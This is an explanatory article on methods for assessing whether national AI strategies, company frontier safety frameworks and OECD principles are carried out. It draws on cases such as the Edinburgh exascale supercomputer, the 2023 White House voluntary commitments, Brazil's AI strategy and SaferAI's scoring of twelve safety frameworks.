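# Assessing whether national AI strategies, company safety frameworks and international AI principles are carried out

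## What is promised, and what counts as carrying it out

Assessing whether AI commitments are implemented means finding out whether governments, companies and international bodies do what their published texts on artificial intelligence (AI) say they will do. A commitment is a statement in such a text that a named body will do something, and implementation is doing it. Auditors, parliamentary committees, journalists and academic researchers make these assessments, and they borrow most of their concepts from older work on public programmes and organisations. Whether an implemented commitment does any good is a separate question, and treating the two as one causes much confusion.

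### Three kinds of text

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for AI, with aims and sometimes actions, budgets and deadlines. Britain's came in two parts. The first, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, is an independent report with 50 recommendations, led by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs a public research agency. The report is not binding, but ministers made commitments in their January 2025 reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response*. They responded to each recommendation, mostly with "Agree", and set a delivery date for each. The reply binds the government only politically. It is not a law, a later government may drop it, and a minister who ignores it risks awkward questions in Parliament and bad press coverage.

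A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules for when a model counts as dangerous and what the developer will then do. The company writes the framework, can rewrite it, and is the only body bound by it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. For biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025. A company that broke its own framework used to risk only its reputation, but California's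 SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

International principles apply to many bodies at once and bind each of them only loosely. The best-known set is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities met four times to scope the principles, a committee of member states drafted the text, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. The text contains five principles, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for national policy. Governments that adhere to it are to "promote and implement" the principles, and the ministers called on everyone who builds or operates AI to do the same.

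The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the principles. A legal guide, JD Supra's *AI Watch*, describes OECD recommendations as political commitments that adherents are expected to try to honour. States that do not honour them face no penalty. The closest thing to a consequence is a report that the drafting committee must give the OECD's Council after five years and regularly thereafter. In 2024 the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the principles. That conclusion is a self-report, meaning evidence from the body under assessment, because the adherents' own delegates sit on the committee.

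### From text to effect

A promise in one of these documents goes through several stages before it can achieve its aim. Someone with authority adopts it, and a named body takes responsibility for it and gets money and staff. Work then begins, people outside the project change what they do, and, if all goes well, the intended outcome follows. A British promise to build a national supercomputer, for example, has stalled, restarted and fallen behind schedule since 2023.

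The Conservative government announced the exascale supercomputer in March 2023 as part of a £900 million package, according to The Engineer's *Edinburgh set to host new exascale supercomputer*. In October it named the University of Edinburgh as the preferred site. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, reported the news in *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023) and said the machine would be fifty times as fast as any existing British one. The promise looked firm because it had a site, a specification and a responsible department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

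In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for other AI computing, the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The department responsible said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on housing for the computer. In November the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a House of Lords committee that he had cut nothing because the programme "did not exist in the first place". He said nobody had been able to point to a single departmental paper confirming the funds, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle: Edinburgh supercomputer ‘did not exist’ without funding* (2024).

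Kyle's defence has some academic support. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early article on the subject, says implementation begins only after legislators have acted and committed funds, because a policy can't be completed before it has been started. By that definition, the Edinburgh machine of 2023 was not a failure of implementation. The definition is sensible for studying how well an agency runs a programme, but it is a poor way to judge whether a government kept its promises, because it excludes any promise that ministers declined to fund. An adopted promise that gets no money is still unimplemented, and it is useful to record the stage at which it stopped.

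The second attempt has gone further. A UK government press release, *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer* (2025), confirmed up to £750 million in June 2025, and the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) followed in July with a plan to bring the system online in 2027. By November, procurement had started and EPCC (2025) hoped to deploy by the middle of 2027. Builders broke ground in June 2026. In September, when a minister came to sign the last beam of the steel frame, EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) gave the expected start as early 2028. Work is therefore under way, but the 2027 target will probably be missed, although it can't be counted as missed until the year is over. In January 2025 the government had extended the existing national machine, ARCHER2, only to November 2026, so the delay leaves more than a year for some further arrangement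 to cover.

Nobody has yet used the new computer, so its effect on anyone's conduct cannot yet be observed. The evidence might come to resemble what exists for ARCHER2. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2025) counted more than 2,100 publications that drew on the machine, more than 2,650 students and postdoctoral researchers who had used it, and 123 commercial organisations with direct or indirect access. These figures measure use but do not show what the same people would have done without the machine.

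London Economics estimated ARCHER2's benefits by comparing it with two hypothetical alternatives. Compared with having no such machine, it estimated benefits of £4.3 billion, or £8.3 for each £1 of public money, with a 90 per cent range of £4.6 to £24.1 per £1. Compared with keeping the older ARCHER running, it estimated that each additional £1 brought £9.5. About 87 per cent of the £4.3 billion comes from estimated spillovers of academic research into the wider economy, which London Economics calls inherently difficult to value. Without the spillovers and the intrinsic value of publications, the benefits are about £517 million against £99.6 million spent on the machine, or £5.2 per £1. A research council that had co-funded ARCHER2 commissioned the study. Later accounts tend to omit the range. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), for example, reports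 only that ARCHER2 generated £8 per £1 invested.

### Joint decisions and decoupling

Edinburgh started building without the money, whereas a federal agency in Oakland, California, had the money in the 1960s but could not get the building done. The US Economic Development Administration was to finance an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that local people seemed in favour and there was little open conflict, yet almost nothing had happened after several years. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the case famous in their book *Implementation* (1973). They blamed everyday causes rather than any one culprit, above all the number of participants who each had to agree and keep agreeing. They called this the complexity of joint action.

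Pressman and Wildavsky argue that a project can be likely to fail even when everyone whose agreement it needs is very likely to say yes. If a project needs *n* independent agreements, each with probability *p* of coming through, the chance that all of them come through is *pⁿ*. With twenty agreements at 95 per cent each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With seventy, the number they counted in Oakland, it falls below 3 per cent.

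On these figures hardly any large programme would ever succeed, yet some do. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that the model's probabilities had no empirical basis and that it fitted only one special case of implementation. The result depends heavily on the assumption that each participant is asked only once. If each can be asked once more after a refusal, with the same odds, the chance of agreement at each step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance that all seventy steps succeed is about 84 per cent. If the seventy agreements are instead bundled into seven package deals at 95 per cent each, the overall chance is about 70 per cent. Edinburgh looks more like these amended versions than the original, because the project stopped for lack of one decision, on money, which a second attempt supplied. Pressman and Wildavsky's work is still a good guide to where to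 look, since an assessor can list everyone whose agreement a promise needs and find out who has not yet given it.

Joint action explains failure among people who mean well. Sociologists have also described organisations that keep a formal policy while their daily work goes on without it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because others expect them to, and then keep those structures separate from the work so that neither disrupts the other. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to a second gap, in which an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the practice does little to achieve the policy's aim. Either gap is called decoupling if it lasts, so a single missed deadline does not qualify.

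The second gap is harder to catch. *Successful failure* (2021), a Harvard working paper, gives the example of South Africa, where governments produced programmes, laws and infrastructure to reduce unemployment. Some were showcased as models for other countries, yet unemployment rose from 20 per cent in 1994 to 35 per cent in 2021. This only suggests that the measures failed, because unemployment might have risen further without them. Something similar could happen with AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, points out that a company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or hire outside auditors who lack the expertise or independence to be useful. The company could then follow its framework fully without becoming any safer.

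### Weak, broken or not shown

Critics who say that a company or government "isn't living up to its AI commitments" may be reporting any of three different findings: that it promised little, that it broke a promise, or that they cannot find out whether it kept its promises.

A promise's wording shows how weak it is. In the British response, the government agreed to expand its AI Research Resource, a pool of public computing power, at least twentyfold by 2030. The later roadmap gives the increase as 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second). The same response labels six consecutive recommendations about a National Data Library "Agree", but for each of them the department only promises to explore how it will take the recommendation forward, with further details to come by summer 2025. A couple of meetings and a web page would be enough to keep that promise.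 Company texts also contain weak wording. The framework of Elon Musk's company xAI, as METR quotes it, outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Such promises are almost impossible to break, so a clean record of keeping them is very weak evidence of action.

An assessor can find that a promise was broken only if its text is definite and outsiders can observe the act, or failure to act, that broke it. Stelling and colleagues cite the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's tests, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The British government also clearly missed a deadline, though the delay hardly matters. It said it would publish its long-term compute strategy in spring 2025, but the roadmap that served as the strategy came out in July.

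Very often, outsiders cannot tell whether a commitment has been met. OpenAI's rule depends on whether risks are "sufficiently minimized", and outsiders see the release but not the judgement behind it. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may be too low for a company with strong internal practice and thin documents, and too high for one with fine documents and poor follow-through. They also accept that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. Governments can be just as opaque. Britain's response set up a unit to report regularly on progress to the Technology Secretary, which is a commitment to inform a minister, not the public. The right verdict in such cases is "not shown", meaning that the available evidence establishes neither that the body met the commitment nor that it breached it. In October 2023, that was the right verdict on the money for Edinburgh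 for anyone without access to the department's accounts.

Getting beyond "not shown" takes evidence, and some kinds come closer than others to what people actually did. Published documents show what a body promised and, if someone has kept the old versions, what it later removed. Self-reports are plentiful, but they come from an interested party and tend to count what is easy to count. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* reports more than 1 million courses delivered alongside an ambition to upskill 10 million workers, but the number of courses delivered is not the number of workers trained. Budgets show whether anyone has paid for the promise. Internal records, such as test logs, minutes and contracts, come closest to daily practice, but outsiders rarely see them without a legal power or an invitation. Testimony can reveal decisions that nobody wrote down, but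 it depends on the witness's memory and motives. For example, the minister who said that no paper existed for the Edinburgh supercomputer had just shelved the project.

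## Turning a published promise into a test

Assessors can use evidence only once they have decided what it needs to show, and most published promises don't specify this. In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects ranging from red-teaming (attacking their own models to find faults) to research on climate change. The text is about three pages long and doesn't define how much a company must do to meet each commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to the 16 companies that eventually signed. The paper includes every question, rule and answer, so readers can check each step of the conversion and see where it goes wrong.

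### Fixing the text and taking it apart

Assessment starts with saving a dated copy of the text, because a promise can change while keeping the same name. The White House published two versions of companies' voluntary AI commitments in 2023. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July version, limits its commitments about particular models to those more powerful than the industry frontier, and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed in September, applies to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Its red-teaming commitment is also weaker. The July signatories promised "significant attention" to five kinds of risk, including a model's capacity to copy itself, while the September signatories promised it only where a risk is relevant to the model's capabilities and use.

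The next step is to extract the commitments, since not every sentence in such a text is one. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which University of Toronto researchers use to check what the G7 and other summits promise, has workable rules for this. A commitment must be discrete, precise, politically binding, collectively agreed and about the future. Verbs such as "pledge", "agree" and even "seek" count as binding, "encourage" and "support" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "urge" do not. "And" normally divides a sentence into two commitments, but "or" does not, because doing either thing keeps the promise. A list after "including" does not automatically add commitments, so a G7 promise to tackle all sources of terrorist financing, followed by seven examples, counts as one.

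Assessors can still disagree about how to apply these rules. Under the manual, a series of measures towards one outcome usually counts as one commitment, but a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and alternative sources counts as two. Assessors should therefore record how they split each sentence so that others can redo the count.

Each commitment then needs a record of who acts, what they do, under what condition, what evidence would show they did it, and by when. In the sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, the actor is each company that signed. The act is to publish a report covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial tests. The condition is a significant new public release of a model within scope, and the evidence is the published report. The commitment sets no deadline, so the assessor has to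 choose one, and the day of release seems the natural choice.

The coding scheme in Mikulaschek and Perry's (2012) *Understanding Compliance with Security Council Demands* suggests two refinements. It records each addressee of a United Nations demand separately, and it distinguishes demands for a result from demands for continuous behaviour. AI companies make both kinds of promise. A promise to publish a report with a new model calls for a result, so a coder can check whether the report was published. A promise to restrict access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has to be kept every day, so a security document from 2023 cannot show that the company still kept it in 2024.

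The record should also preserve how strongly each promise is worded. "Will" commits a body to act, "aim to" commits it only to try, and "may" does not commit it to anything. The wording varies within the White House text. Companies "will" develop tools for recognising content their systems made, they commit "generally" to protecting children, and the forum they join "can" help them share information about risks.

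The record should also include escape clauses. The sixth commitment covers tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as companies can responsibly disclose them. A missing test result may therefore be a breach or a permitted omission, and often only the company knows which.

### Eight commitments, thirty questions

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each indicator from the commitments, to stay close to what the companies had signed. Each commitment has between two indicators (for rewarding outsiders who report faults) and seven (for public reporting). A company scores 1 on an indicator if its public documents show that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 resulting scores. The average company scored 53 per cent.

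Every indicator counts equally towards a company's total, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewards for outsiders, although the White House text does not rank one above the other. Stelling and colleagues assign explicit weights to their criteria, so readers can at least see the choice and dispute it.

Commitment seven was among the hardest to turn into a test. Its heading is about prioritising research on societal risks, including harmful bias. The sentence that follows commits companies to five things: giving trust and safety teams power, doing more AI safety research, improving privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues made an indicator for each of the first four but not for the fifth, presumably because it was too vague.

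The heading got no indicator of its own either. It calls for research on avoiding bias, and the software company Adobe does research on fairness in AI, but the scorers gave Adobe a 0 because they did not regard fairness research as safety research.

Even after the split, "empower trust and safety teams" is too vague to score. These teams deal with the abuse and harmful use of a company's products, and almost any company could claim to empower its own, and no outsider could contradict it. Wang and colleagues therefore required that the company explicitly identify such a team and that its documents show the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

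Only two companies passed. Google's trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews before products launch, and the safety team at Inflection, a chatbot developer, may block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but failed because the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. That result may reflect what OpenAI calls its teams as much as what they can do.

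The added rule also differs between the body of the paper, which requires either resources or authority, and the appendix, which requires both. The published reasons for the two passes mention authority but not resources, so perhaps nobody should have passed under the appendix's version. A better rule would name the power that matters, such as the power to delay a launch, and the document that would show that someone has it.

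### One action in Brazil's strategy

National strategies are harder to turn into tests because they contain many more actions and often don't specify who should carry them out. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) propose a two-step method in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and try it on Brazil's 2021 strategy (EBIA).

The first step is to find indicators that other countries consider important. Pelissari and colleagues began with 56 candidates from a Brazilian research centre affiliated with the science ministry and looked for them in the strategies of 12 countries. Nine were common enough to keep. They added 21 more after closely studying the five strategies that used indicators systematically, those of Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico. In the second step, they compared the 30 indicators with EBIA's nine themes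 and marked a match wherever an indicator served a theme's purpose or at least one of its actions.

The comparison exposed several gaps. EBIA did not initially assign its actions to anyone in particular, and it lacked clear objectives and goals. Three of the 30 indicators did not fit its grid of themes: revenue from AI products, new research groups and large computing centres. The public security theme contains six actions, including supervision of how the authorities use AI, but matched only one indicator, "ethical pillars in AI".

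The method is useful for finding out whether a strategy has measurable aims, but it is a much weaker test of implementation. Most of the 30 indicators describe the state of AI in a country, such as its number of patents or startups, which can grow even if the government carries out none of its promised actions. Pelissari and colleagues considered matching indicators to single actions but rejected the idea because it would take 1,350 to 4,050 manual comparisons. Testing implementation does not require those comparisons, because each action needs one indicator of its own. EBIA has about 50 actions by the paper's count, or more than 70 by the list in its appendix.

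One of those actions, implementing AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022, is unusually definite because it has a number and a date, but an assessor still has to fill several gaps. No organization is responsible for the total. "Implement" might mean a pilot or a finished system, and "by 2022" might mean the start of the year or the end. EBIA also mentions that the federal audit court and the public prosecutors already used AI successfully, so the government could conceivably reach 12 partly by counting existing systems.

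A workable indicator might be: "Between the strategy's adoption and 31 December 2022, did at least 12 federal services bring a new AI system into regular use?" The evidence would be a list of services with launch dates, and some proof that each system was running. The assessor added the words "new" and "regular" and should mark them as additions in the record.

None of the 30 indicators would answer this question. The original 56 included the use of AI by federal and state agencies, but the first step removed it because too few foreign strategies used that measure. The method therefore discarded the indicator closest to one of EBIA's most testable promises. Many other actions are too vague for any indicator to test. For example, EBIA promises to "encourage" the retention of technology specialists in Brazil, and a single speech might satisfy that.

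### Scales and verdicts

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers because narrow questions leave scorers less room for judgement, though they accept that such answers lose information. Graded scales keep more of it if each grade is defined. *G1. Policy commitment*, an indicator in Ranking Digital Rights' index of technology and telecommunications companies, assesses whether a company has formally committed to both freedom of expression and privacy. A company that mentions only one gets partial credit, and two scorers would probably agree on which companies qualify.

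The G7 scale leaves more to judgement. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the commitment. It then converts the scores to percentages, so a 0 becomes 50 per cent. One commitment was to sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI. Six of the eight members (the European Union counts as one) scored +1 and two scored 0, which gives 88 per cent. If only full compliance counted, the figure would be 75 per cent. On another commitment, to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, no member fully complied, but the score is still 31 per cent.

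An older scale from the G7 Research Group tied its grades to stages, so a grade at least indicates how far the work had got. One stage required evidence that a government had allocated its own money, a later one required evidence that it had started or changed programmes, and the last was full implementation.

For AI commitments, five verdicts seem to be enough. They keep the simplicity of yes-or-no questions but separate cases that a 0 would merge.

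| Verdict | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Evidence for every part of the indicator, by the deadline if there is one | EBIA promised an AI observatory, and Brazil launched one in 2024 |
| Partly met | Evidence that the body did a definite part of what it promised, and evidence that it did not do the rest on time | Britain published its long-term compute strategy, but late |
| Not met | Evidence that the body did not do what it promised, or did the opposite | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card |
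| Not shown | A search that finds too little to establish either performance or breach | Meta stated an intention to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of having done so |
| Not applicable | Evidence that the promise does not cover the case, or that its condition or deadline has not arrived | Anthropic made no audio or image models in 2024, so it had none to watermark |

Whether missing evidence means a promise was "not met" or only "not shown" depends on what the body promised to make public. Wang and colleagues note that only the sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company that releases a model within scope without publishing safety evaluations has breached that commitment, unless the escape clause applies. Silence about a programme against insider threats does not show a breach, because no company promised to describe one.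 Wang and colleagues score both cases 0, but acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence.

A promise should not be rated "partly met" for effort alone. The Edinburgh supercomputer, for example, is due in 2027. Its steel frame is standing, but the verdict is "not applicable" until the deadline passes, with a note of the date to check again.

Promises that do not apply to a company should be left out of its percentage score. The paper's scores for Palantir, a data analytics company, show why. The scorers believed that Palantir develops no frontier models, so the appendix gives it full marks by default for protecting model weights, which brings its total to 14 out of 30, or 47 per cent. But the body of the paper gives it zero for that commitment and 37 per cent overall. Four more of the 14 points are defaults for watermarking, because Palantir's flagship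 models generate no audio or images. Without the seven inapplicable questions, it would have 7 points out of 23, or 30 per cent. Publishing the number of commitments under each verdict is safer than publishing a single percentage.

### Splitting too finely and reading too much in

Splitting the easy part of a promise into several indicators raises a company's score. Four of the seven indicators on public reporting cover whether a company describes its model's capabilities, limitations, proper uses and improper uses. Developers have commercial reasons to advertise what a model can do, and their terms of service usually list forbidden uses anyway. The other three cover whether it reports safety evaluations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial tests. Stability AI, which makes image generators, met the four descriptive indicators and none of the other three, so it scored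 57 per cent on the commitment. The White House text puts the four descriptive items in a single clause. If they were a single indicator, Stability AI would have scored 25 per cent.

The best protection is to fix the split before looking at any evidence. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as they scored and found disagreements. This probably made their answers more consistent, but they had seen companies' documents before they finished setting the standard. An assessor can also recalculate the result under a second reasonable split and report both figures.

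The opposite mistake is to require more than the body promised, so that a promise it kept is recorded as broken. In the fourth White House commitment, companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues made each alternative a separate indicator. Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe had extended existing programmes to AI, while Inflection, which had none, had started one. All five scored 50 per cent, although the commitment required only one of the two alternatives. Under the Toronto manual's rule for "or", all five would have met the commitment in full, and the average score for this commitment across the 16 companies would rise from 34 to 50 per cent.

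An indicator can also require something that the promise only described as possible. Companies promised to join a forum that "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks, but nine companies received a 0 because the scorers did not find that their forum shared sensitive information among its members.

Using the wrong version of the text has a similar effect. The red-teaming indicator requires all 16 companies to cover every risk in the July list. This is fair to Google, which signed in July and failed because its published red-teaming did not cover tool use. But Adobe and Stability AI, which signed the September text, failed a test that includes self-replication, a risk that is not relevant to image generators. They might well have fallen short on bias, which clearly is relevant, but the indicator should have required coverage of only the relevant risks.

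There is also a case for reading a promise broadly, in light of its purpose. Wang and colleagues base their criteria on the goals behind the commitments as well as the wording, and a strictly literal assessor would give credit for many token actions. Under their rubric, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A sensible compromise is to base the verdict on the wording and report any stricter test separately, as the assessor's own standard.

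## What comparing texts can and cannot show

The easiest way to use a set of indicators is to apply it to many published texts at once. The documents are public, and readers can check each judgement against the wording. Such comparisons can show who promised most and most clearly, but they are not evidence of who behaves best.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, all then at the organisation SaferAI, published their comparison of 12 safety frameworks in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They scored each framework on 65 criteria and gave reasons for all 780 scores. They left out model cards and research papers, partly because these may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described in a 2022 paper how it had attacked its own models to look for unforeseen risks, but that paper does not commit the company to doing so again.

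The criteria come from a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, adapting established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos and two of his co-authors also worked on the comparison. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, so a low score means that a framework falls well short of what they think a high-risk industry should write down, not that the company lags behind other AI developers.

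The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 50 per cent for decent coverage with important gaps and 100 per cent for exemplary coverage, with four other scores in between. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

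One criterion is whether a company describes the greatest risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75 per cent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. No company states what probability of a severe outcome it would consider unacceptable.

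The table gives the scores from Stelling and colleagues in per cent. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
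| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Best of each combined | 47 | 28 | 54 | 75 | 51 |

The last row gives the score a framework would get if it copied the best answer any company gave on each criterion. That score, 51 per cent, is almost three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that much stronger frameworks are already feasible.

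The true figure is probably higher than 51. The combined score for risk analysis is 28 per cent, the same as OpenAI's own score, although other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, and OpenAI scored 10. Combining the companies' best answers should therefore give more than 28. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low combined score for risk analysis may mean that good methods do not exist yet, but the score has to be corrected before it can support that inference.

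The ranking is also less reliable than the finding that scores are generally low. Anthropic ranks above OpenAI only because of the governance dimension. Without it, OpenAI would average 33 per cent and Anthropic 29, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. G42's third place also deserves caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as the paper discloses in a footnote. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

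Some gaps would remain however the criteria were weighted. Eight frameworks scored 0 per cent on processes for finding previously unknown risks, and the other four scored 10 per cent. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, was 6 per cent.

Even a perfect score would rate only what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should document these practices publicly, so a poor framework is a failing even if the company works carefully in private. But they also write that "we cannot determine from published documentation alone whether commitments translate to practice".

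The results of Stelling and colleagues hint that what companies promise can differ from what they do. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top-scoring company was not one of the five that the researchers regard as leading in AI capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders could perhaps learn from the others. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier may promise more because they face less pressure to act on what they publish.

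Broader evidence can reverse a ranking based on text. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind here, by 21 per cent to 20, because its framework is more explicit about threats and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### Recording what is there without grading it

METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compared the same 12 documents in *Common Elements* but did not grade them. It recorded which of nine elements each framework contains. All 12 contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a policy on updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven contain a commitment to run tests designed to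 bring out a model's full abilities.

The entry on accountability shows how much an inventory leaves out. METR defines accountability as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, and finds it in every framework. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the same frameworks 0 for internal audit, and found that only Anthropic's clearly described an executive responsible for risk. Cohere's framework scored 7 per cent for governance. These findings are compatible with METR's because almost every company mentions oversight but few describe it in detail.

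METR's approach requires less judgement. Readers can settle a disagreement about an entry by checking the framework, whereas two reasonable people could read the same passage and still disagree about whether it deserves 25 or 50 per cent. METR's table is therefore the better source for claims about what is common in the industry. It does not show whether the industry promises enough, and a framework that "contains" an element may contain very little of it. For example, xAI is one of the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but as Stelling and colleagues quote it, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risk unjustifiable.

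### Comparing a text with its earlier self

When a company revises its framework, readers can judge the new version against the old one, a standard the company itself chose. Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both weakened some of their commitments without clear justification.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the version of August 2025, the commitment to external testing is gone, and xAI "may notify" law enforcement. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, which the later version dropped. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability. A draft does not bind anyone, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but the timing is awkward.

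Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, whereas version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research no longer gives the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress and now mentions only substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

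These findings about the documents are firm, but they don't show whether the councils still meet every week. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company can strengthen its practice while simplifying its text, and that the original promises may have been badly designed. They object that neither company published reasons that would let outsiders tell an improvement from a retreat. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally.

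### Strategies and principles in twelve countries

A similar comparison covers governments in 12 countries, including Albania and Switzerland. Each country's supreme audit institution, the independent body that audits the state's spending and performance, answered a shared set of questions about AI. EUROSAI, the European organisation of these institutions, published the combined results in March 2026.

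Even a count of national AI strategies can depend on how drafts are classified. A chart in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) shows seven of the 12 countries (58 per cent) with dedicated AI strategies. The accompanying text lists only six with approved strategies (Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland) and describes Albania as drafting one. The chart puts Lithuania, whose government never approved its 2019 draft, in a separate category for unapproved drafts. Albania could have been put there too, which would have lowered the share with dedicated strategies to 50 per cent.

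EUROSAI counts North Macedonia among the countries that have included AI in a broader digital strategy and among those with a plan in several phases. But the country's auditors, whose summary is in an appendix, concluded that its public sector was not prepared to use AI, citing the absence of a strategic and legal framework and of action plans. The two accounts may refer to different documents or dates. Still, anyone relying on the chart would think North Macedonia had a plan, although its auditors saw no adequate one.

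Eight of the ten countries that answered reported that their plans refer to all five of the OECD's values-based principles. A plan can do this in a single sentence, so it can endorse accountability before anyone has decided who is responsible for a mistaken decision by a public AI system. When EUROSAI asked how countries ensure that they follow the OECD's best practices, only five of 11 mentioned monitoring and periodic reviews. Every country reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a separate AI budget.

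Data sharing is a better test because a policy is supposed to make it possible. All ten countries that answered had a formal policy on the conditions under which ministries may share data. Eight described what prevents ministries from sharing it. Six named legal and governance obstacles such as lengthy approvals, five named incompatible systems or data in poor condition, and two named institutions reluctant to give up control. The question was worded as if something was preventing sharing, so we can't tell from the answers how much data ministries share. The answers do show that the same governments have rules for sharing data and serious difficulty using them, and EUROSAI itself warns against equating the policy with the practice.

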